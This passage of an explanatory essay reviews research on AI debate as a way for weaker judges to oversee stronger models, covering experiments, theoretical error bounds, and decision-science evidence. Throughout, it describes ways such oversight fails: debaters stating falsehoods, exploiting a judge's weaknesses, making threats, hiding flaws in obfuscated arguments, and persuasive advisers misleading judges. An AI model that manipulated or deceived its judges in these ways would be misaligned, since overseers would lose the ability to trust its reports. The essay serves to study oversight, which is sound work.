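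Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the experimenters trained the judge on the cells that the programs actually chose. On digits, a judge that also saw the claimed class reached 94 percent accuracy with a single adviser. With debate, it reached 93 to 94 percent when each debater showed two cells at once, and 88 to 89 percent when they alternated. Debate had helped by making up for the judge's failure to account for how the evidence was picked, which this training corrected. The judges were tiny networks, and the experimenters don't rule out that more capable ones could gain more from an opposing debater.

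One variant confirmed that debaters who defend the same answer have no reason to show useful evidence. When the rules let them do so, a trained judge that couldn't see the debaters' claims reached only 58 percent accuracy on digits, slightly less than the original classifier got from random cells. Accuracy rose to between 81 and 88 percent when the opponent named its class only after all the cells had been revealed.

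High accuracy doesn't prove that the evidence was good. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) constructs a dataset in which no single feature carries any information about the class. A classifier that receives one feature from a helper and one from an adversary can still be right every time by using a fixed rule to decode the pair. A person who didn't know the rule would learn nothing from the two features.

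### Stories that the judge can't read

From 2022 on, researchers tried debate on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters have the text, while the judge sees only the question, the possible answers and what the debaters write. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge can see from markings which quotations come from the text. A marked quotation works like a revealed feature, since a debater can choose it but can't forge it. Unlike in a feature debate, the rest of a speech may be false.

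According to Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions. But debate beat consultancy in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see.

Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024. According to the project page *debate simulation*, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making a lone adviser more persuasive reduced it. In the picture experiments, the perfect adviser also reduced the untrained judge's accuracy. The 2024 study with marked quotations trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, which also made the judges more accurate.

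These experiments test the central idea of the feature debate, that two interested parties will bring hidden facts to a judge who can't look for them. They don't explain why judges still make as many mistakes as they do. Each verdict is simply right or wrong, so a wrong one could come from a passage nobody quoted, a false claim nobody challenged or a misreading by the judge. Testing Kovařík and Carey's formula for independent evidence would require measuring the strength of every unquoted passage.

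### A critic for a judge who sees the whole problem

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of that advantage probably comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied checking on its own. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and both then speak in two more rounds. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, only the proposer speaks.

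The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves every solution scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
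| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the three pairings that gained, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Extra advice alone didn't explain the gain, since adding a second consultant who worked independently of the first did not close the gap on the programming problems.

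Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions that occurred together. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct consultancy verdicts they reviewed. After a critic had responded, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent and mostly summarized the disagreement instead.

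With only five pairings, other explanations also fit the results. In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026 after they added mathematics problems, the same researchers write that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Their paper had found that the judge's raw ability did not predict the split.

These results do not test the 2N-argument limit, because the judge could see the whole problem. The judge lacked skill, whereas Kovařík and Carey assume a fully skilled judge.

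### Judges who start out wrong

Feature debate assumes that the judge's prior matches the real frequencies. Carro and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of their judges held a correct general belief about the topic, and the rest held a mistaken one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept false statements about how governments regulated them.

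The experiment had 507 human participants in five conditions. A judge in the basic debate condition chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The table gives the human judges' accuracy.

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
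| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the debate and weighted-vote rows are statistically significant, and the changes in the other two rows are not. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing the second time would also have improved its accuracy on average. Its final accuracy of 57.6 percent is modest for a choice between two statements. The weighted vote, a reanalysis that combines the answers of several judges, shows a larger gain. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

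The judges' confidence was some indication of their accuracy, but they were overconfident. Among debate judges whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, 75 percent were right.

AI judges gained less from debate. When Carro and colleagues did not assign them beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 percent before the debate to 8.1 percent after it, so the debate tended to confirm the belief it had been given.

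Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would explain why AI judges gained so much from the debates about hidden texts, where they started near chance. Unlike in a feature debate, the debaters in their experiment had no source that the judge could check, so nothing prevented them from stating falsehoods.

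### Do more rounds help?

A direct test of the model would keep the questions fixed and measure whether error falls as the debate gets longer. The 2018 digit game comes closest. Going from two rounds to three cut the share of pictures on which a committed liar won by a quarter, from 14.8 to 11.1 percent. The guaranteed bound would have fallen by half if each importance weight were half the previous one, but the two reductions aren't comparable because the bound limits the worst case and nobody knows the pixels' weights. Two debate lengths are also too few to show how quickly error falls as debates lengthen.

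The newer picture experiments also compared two-turn and four-turn debates. The judge saw four cells in both, so the comparison doesn't show how much evidence is enough. Trained judges generally did worse with four turns, and the experimenters found no clear reason.

Elasky and colleagues removed the speeches after the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's score didn't measurably change, and 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts stayed the same. A plausible reason is that one good objection settles many of these problems. A program is wrong if it fails on a single input, so a critic who names that input has nothing important left to add. The longer debates might still be useful for training the debaters, which the experiment didn't examine.

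The other studies can't isolate the effect of debate length. Carro and colleagues always used three rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judges decide when to stop, so the long debates were probably about the questions the judges found hardest, and comparing them with the short ones would mix the effect of length with that of difficulty.

None of these experiments varied only the amount of quoted text, or compared a measured error with L/2^N or the strength of the unheard evidence. The bounds remain untested outside the examples that people construct to satisfy them.

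### Seeing both sides and reporting one

Longer debates would remove only errors that come from missing facts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined AI judges that had all the relevant evidence, with no debaters. For each factual claim, the judges could answer that the evidence supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

On 150 claims that the dataset labeled "conflicting", a panel of three models picked a side 28 times, or 18.7 percent. Four other models, each judging alone, did so on 21 to 48 percent of the claims. The instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail, told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side and gave three examples, so judges with ordinary instructions would probably pick a side more often.

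One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the same evidence supported both sides. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to analyze. They recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and reported one in less than 12 percent of the cases where picking a side was correct. So they could often see the counterevidence, but it didn't change their verdict.

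This casts doubt on the assumption that the judge's final belief reflects every revealed fact. In the painting debate, a fact of strength 1.0 for Alice and another of the same strength for Bob leave the judge where it started. A judge that ignores one of these revealed facts ends up at 73 or 27 percent. The judges also picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it was sufficient. In a debate, such a judge might declare a winner after both debaters had stalled.

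The study doesn't show how large such errors are in log-odds, because its judges chose labels. A judge who leans towards the stronger side of mixed evidence may also be reasoning correctly. Xu couldn't complete an independent check of the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Nobody argued in front of these judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent who kept returning to the neglected fact would have changed their verdicts.

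## How often do real questions and real judges meet the conditions?

A judge who hears all the evidence but ignores part of it breaks one of the feature debate's assumptions. The guarantees also depend on the kind of question, and nobody has surveyed real questions to see how many meet the conditions. Kovařík and Carey did not determine which real debates have independent evidence, shrinking importance or distracting arguments, leaving that to future work. Researchers in decision science and experimental economics have provided partial answers by measuring how evidence combines in ordinary predictions and what people do when it overlaps.

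### When does anyone know the weights beforehand?

To know the importance weights, someone must be able to say, before the debate starts, how much the omitted facts could still change the answer. Kovařík and Carey think people can do this in a few settings, such as a survey in which each argument is another response, or a decision about how many samples an experiment needs. In such a survey, the thousandth response can move the running average by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

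However, that doesn't make a survey a case of known weights. All the answers weigh the same, so, as with the 99 papers, the debaters would have to reveal most of them before the rest could no longer change the result. Pollsters need only 1,000 respondents because they choose them at random. A random sample of 1,000 gives a percentage within about 3 points of the true one 95 percent of the time, however large the population. That accuracy is lost if the debaters pick the respondents themselves, so a survey comes close to the favorable case only if someone draws the order of the answers at random before the debate.

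Medical questions are harder because the weight of one fact depends on others. Most patients aren't allergic to a given antibiotic, so allergy usually doesn't affect the choice, but it rules the drug out for a patient who is allergic. A cap on the weight of allergy has to cover both kinds of patient, so it must be 1. The same goes for kidney failure, pregnancy and every other drug the patient takes. Many legal claims resemble the bridge with its inspections, because the claimant loses by failing to prove even one element. In policy, the list of features is itself uncertain, because the largest effect of a new tax may be one that nobody has thought of.

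### What does one wrong weight cost?

Setting a cap too low when planning a debate does limited damage, as the drains example showed. The damage is much greater if the judge also underrates the fact once it comes up.

Suppose the fifth item in the house survey checks for damp. Its official weight is 1/32 but should be 1/2, with the other items sharing the other half in their old proportions. The house has damp but is otherwise sound, so that item is marked 0 and the others 1. With the correct weights, the house scores 0.5. The judge uses the official weights and thinks each hidden mark is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

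| Rounds | Guarantee under the official weights | Judge's belief | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.859 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.922 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.953 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.961 | 0.461 |

Bob reveals the damp in the first round, but this lowers the judge's score by only 0.016. Alice then uses the remaining rounds to reveal items the judge overrates. The error grows towards 1/2 − 1/32, or about 0.47, while the error allowed by the guarantee shrinks. With the right weights, the error would be 0.12 after one round and below 0.01 after four.

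A longer debate can't correct this, because the debaters can reveal facts but can't argue about how much each fact should count. The judge also becomes more confident with each round, because less of the official weight remains hidden.

### How steeply does importance fall in practice?

Researchers who study quick decision rules call weights noncompensatory if each one is larger than all the later ones put together, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. This condition gives the same guarantee as the surveyor's halving weights. If the items are heard from heaviest to lightest, each one removes more than half of the remaining weight, so less than 1/2^N of the total is left after N items.

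In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek looked for noncompensatory weights in 51 real datasets from fields including medicine, economics, ecology and sports. Each task was to predict which of two objects scores higher on something unknown, such as which of two houses will bring the better return. For each dataset, Şimşek fitted many linear rules, which multiply each attribute by a weight and add up the results. When every attribute was reduced to yes or no, an average of 17 percent of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights, but in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1 percent did. Şimşek also reports that Martignon and Hoffrage had earlier found such weights in at least 3 of 20 datasets, all of which are among the 51.

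Importance weights that strictly halve are therefore uncommon, but a judge could often have stopped early without changing the verdict. Şimşek checked how often the highest-weighted attribute on which two objects differ favors the same object as the full rule. In the median dataset, it did so in 96 percent of comparisons with yes/no attributes and 85 percent with the original numerical ones.

The explanation is that attributes tend to agree. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, studied this using the question of which of two German cities has more people. They used 83 cities and nine yes/no cues, such as whether a city has a university or a team in the top soccer league. One cue, being the national capital, is always right because it applies only to Berlin. Converted to log-odds, the strengths of the other eight are about 2.3, 1.9,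 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the last two are less than half as strong as the cue before them, and the seven weaker cues add up to 6.7, nearly three times the strongest. If strength were all that mattered, a judge who stopped after the strongest cue would be taking a large risk.

Lee and Zhang calculated how many more cues a person would have to check before the chance of a reversal fell below 5 percent. When they ignored the cues' tendency to agree, many comparisons required searching well beyond the first useful cue. When they accounted for it and put the most reliable cues first, no comparison between Italian cities required any further search.

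A debate adds an opponent who looks for the exceptions, so anyone arguing for the smaller city will cite the one cue that favors it. The decision studies also estimated their weights from objects whose true values they knew, such as the populations of all 83 cities. People who need a debate usually have no such data for their question.

### What if three arguments share one source?

The second favorable case requires independent evidence, and the city data give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by assuming independence when it is absent. Lee and Zhang compared a method that adds up all the cues as if they were independent with one that records how often each combination of cues goes with the larger city, which is about the best anyone could do with those cues. Adding up the cues gave the right answer for 74.0 percent of the German pairs, and using the recorded combinations did so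 for 80.0 percent. In the Italian, American and British data the gap was between 1 and 5 percentage points. Using only the best cue that separated the two cities was about as accurate as adding up all the cues.

These figures count only right and wrong verdicts. Overlapping evidence distorts the judge's confidence more than the verdict, and confidence determines the payoff in a feature debate. Suppose an old auction catalogue lists the museum's painting as genuine, and such an entry is four times as likely for a genuine work as for a copy. A judge who starts from even odds should then be 80 percent confident that the painting is genuine. A biography and a museum database both copied the entry, and Alice presents all three sources. A judge who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and arrives at 98 percent.

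Bob reveals a pigment that is ten times as likely in a copy as in a genuine painting. The correct odds that the painting is genuine are 4 to 10, or 29 percent. The judge who counted the catalogue entry three times gets odds of 64 to 10, or 86 percent. The judge reaches the wrong verdict even though every statement in the debate was true. Alice can also keep arguing as long as there are more copies of the catalogue entry to cite.

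Partial overlap is harder to notice. For measurements that follow a bell curve, n equally good pieces of evidence with a correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation that remains once the fact in question is fixed. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained at the same school, are worth 1.8 independent experts, and adding more experts from that school could never bring the total above 2. Each further expert adds much less than the one before, so a judge who knew the correlation could stop early, but a judge who assumes independence will treat the tenth expert as equally informative as the first.

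People do count repeated evidence more than once. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants formed estimates from several signals. One group's signals partly repeated each other, and another group got equivalent information without the repetition, so both groups should have given the same estimates. The paper scores each participant's estimates on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping signals and 0.05 in the group without, with 47 people in each. Higher stakes made almost no difference, with medians of 0.65 and 0.02.

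In a simpler version of the task, the median score with overlapping signals fell to 0, although individuals still varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that complexity is a main cause. This suggests that a debater could help by pointing out that three arguments have the same source, and that a debater could hide the overlap by making the case complicated. If a score of 0.68 carried over to log-odds, which the experiment didn't test, the museum's judge would be at about 72 percent after hearing about the pigment, still favoring the wrong answer.

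*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) found that participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. Discounting every argument that might overlap with another would therefore sometimes make a judge less accurate.

### How much harm does a wrong prior do?

In the committee example, the judge thought each of five members had a 1 in 100 chance of voting yes, and the question was whether the number of yes votes was odd. Suppose Alice has to argue for "odd" and Bob for "even", over two rounds. If at most two members voted yes, the honest debater can reveal every yes vote and win. If three or more did, whoever speaks last wins.

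Three or more yes votes occur in about one in 100,000 committees if the judge's prior is right, but in half of all committees if each member actually votes yes half the time. Since a coin flip decides who speaks last, the false answer wins a quarter of the debates in the second case, and the judge is confident in it each time.

Known importance weights protect against a wrong prior because their guarantee doesn't depend on the prior. Independent evidence offers less protection. A judge who starts at 10 percent when the right starting point is 50 percent stays off by 2.2 in log-odds throughout the debate, so evidence that should lead to 90 percent leads this judge to only 50 percent. The error becomes harmless only if the evidence on one side is overwhelming.

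Small mistakes about what each fact is worth can do even more damage. Suppose the museum's judge believes that a clean X-ray patch is 1.05 times as likely in a copy as in a genuine painting, when the correct ratio is 1.2. Each patch then has a strength of about 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the error is repeated for all 40 patches. Even a judge who has heard all 43 facts would be at 3.0 − 40 × 0.05 = +1.0, which makes the painting 73 percent likely to be genuine. With the correct ratio, the probability is 0.7 percent. Few people could tell the two ratios apart from experience.

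A model of a biased judge leaves out some of the ways a human judge can fail. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters who find and exploit a particular judge's weakness, or who resort to bribes and threats. A threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

### What do a few wrong verdicts cost in training?

Real systems have to learn from verdicts how the judge will react, and some verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues model this learning as a long series of questions. On each question, the first debater proposes an answer, both debaters present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, and at first they don't know which arguments will convince the judge.

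One construction in their proofs shows how errors accumulate. Suppose training repeats the same yes/no question. If the true answer is "yes", exactly one of forty possible arguments will convince the judge, but the debaters don't know which. If it is "no", none will. Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try all forty in twenty debates. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those debates, they make ten mistakes before they know the answer.

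If the judge may fail to recognize the convincing argument up to five times, a single rejection no longer rules out an argument, so the debaters have to try each one six times. That takes 120 debates and leads to 60 mistakes. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, this strategy makes (k + 1) × d mistakes. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues also prove that, for any problem that debaters can learn with d mistakes, a randomized method makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average.

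In another of their examples, the judge's verdict depends on which arguments come up, and it is right for three of the four possible pairs. A learner who goes with the majority of past verdicts will make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the series of debates. But if the judge also gets a randomly chosen third of the debates wrong whatever the arguments, only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of all verdicts are right. The verdicts then contain no information about the correct answer, and the learner will keep being wrong half the time however many it sees.

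The debaters in these examples cooperate to find out what the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues also describe a case in which cooperating debaters make one mistake and opposed debaters can be wrong on every second question, even though every verdict is right. The opposed debaters keep guessing at random on a question whose answer the verdicts have already revealed. This guessing is optimal only by a standard that considers the worst possible series of questions, and debaters trained by a real method would probably learn the pattern.

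These problems show that a judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time won't always produce a system that is wrong about 1 percent of the time. Because they are all constructed, they don't show that wrong verdicts usually multiply in practice.

### Does it matter if one debater is better?

Kovařík and Carey expect a stronger debater to win some debates even when the weaker one has the better case. They also expect a losing debater to complicate the debate, because a more random outcome improves its chances. Both happen when people play Go. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying unequal debaters by giving two copies of the same program different amounts of computing time.

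With known importance weights, the guarantee depends on what each debater can do alone. If the truth is near 1, only the debater pushing the judge's belief up has to be competent, and the guarantee holds even if the other debater is weak.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the honest debater is weak. In the debate about the sound house, suppose Alice can't tell which items matter and talks about door handles for three rounds. The even-handed judge then stays at about 0.5 when the true score is 1, so the error is about 0.5 instead of the guaranteed maximum of 0.125.

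With independent evidence, a weak debater shows less of its side's total strength. If Bob discovers only twenty of the forty clean patches, the judge ends a forty-round debate at log-odds of −1.0, or 27 percent, instead of 0.7 percent. The verdict is still right, but it would be wrong in any shorter debate where he finds fewer than fifteen patches.

Two copies of the same AI model are equally skilled in general, but one side of a question may be harder for them to argue than the other. In the problem of obfuscated arguments, for example, a flaw in a long argument can be easy to create and very hard to find. Giving both debaters more computing power doesn't make these two tasks equally difficult.

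### How restrictive are the favorable cases?

Kovařík and Carey call the favorable cases restrictive, since people seldom know when arguments will start to lose their force. But they think most realistic debates aren't as bad as the worst case, in which any new argument can overturn everything before it. For important moral questions where the best answer does keep flipping, they suggest that AI debate may be a bad idea.

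The first half has good support. Only about one in six fitted rules had noncompensatory weights, the strengths of the city cues fall slowly, and people who receive overlapping information often count it more than once. The guarantee doesn't require weights that halve, but Şimşek's results suggest that short debates with strong guarantees will be rare.

The second half fits the finding that the first useful attribute usually favors the same option as the full rule. But that figure covers all pairs, including easy ones that nobody would debate, such as those where one option cumulatively dominates the other. This means it is at least as good on the most important attribute, at least as good on the top two added together, and so on down the list. In Şimşek's example, one pile has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and another has three one-dollar coins, five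 fifty-cent coins and one ten-cent coin. The first pile has more dollar coins, more coins of the top two kinds and more coins in total, so it is worth more. Anyone who knows the order of the weights can settle such a case without a debate.

On average, 87 percent of the pairs with yes/no attributes and 58 percent of those with numerical attributes were like this. In these pairs the first useful attribute can't disagree with the full rule, so all the disagreements (7 and 17 percent of all pairs) must occur in the remaining 13 and 42 percent. Later evidence reversed the first impression in about half of these harder pairs with yes/no attributes and about 40 percent of those with numerical ones.

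This rough calculation uses averages over very different datasets, all of them about predictions whose outcomes someone could look up. It suggests that Kovařík and Carey are right about questions in general but too optimistic about the ones people would bring to a debate. Still, the first impression held up about half the time or more among the harder pairs. This is better than the committee question, where a judge with a fair prior learns nothing until the last vote is revealed.

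### Which case does a question resemble?

1. Can the debaters reveal every relevant fact in the time available? If each debater has room for all of them, the answer is reliable and none of the other conditions matters, as long as the honest debater knows which facts are relevant.
2. Could one unlikely fact reverse the answer, whatever else is true? Then the question resembles the bridge or the drug trial. Facts alone won't settle it in a short debate, and the debaters need to be able to challenge each other's claims.
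3. Do past cases with known outcomes show how much all the later facts together can change the answer? If so, treat the question as one with known importance weights and choose the number of rounds from that total. A guess about which facts usually matter isn't enough.
4. If the judge already knew the answer, would one argument still help to predict another? If it would, combine the arguments that share a source before counting them. If it wouldn't, the evidence is independent.
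5. If the evidence is independent, how many weak facts could each side still have? Without a limit on that number, the judge can predict who will win a debate of fixed length but not how far the result is from the truth.
6. Is the correct answer true by a wide margin, as when two-thirds of all studies agree? Then a random check of the facts will usually be quicker and safer than letting the debaters choose them.
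7. On earlier questions of the same kind, how often was the judge right, and how often did the judge's verdict change when the debaters switched sides or speaking order? A judge with a poor record on known answers makes any guarantee from the other questions on this list worth much less.
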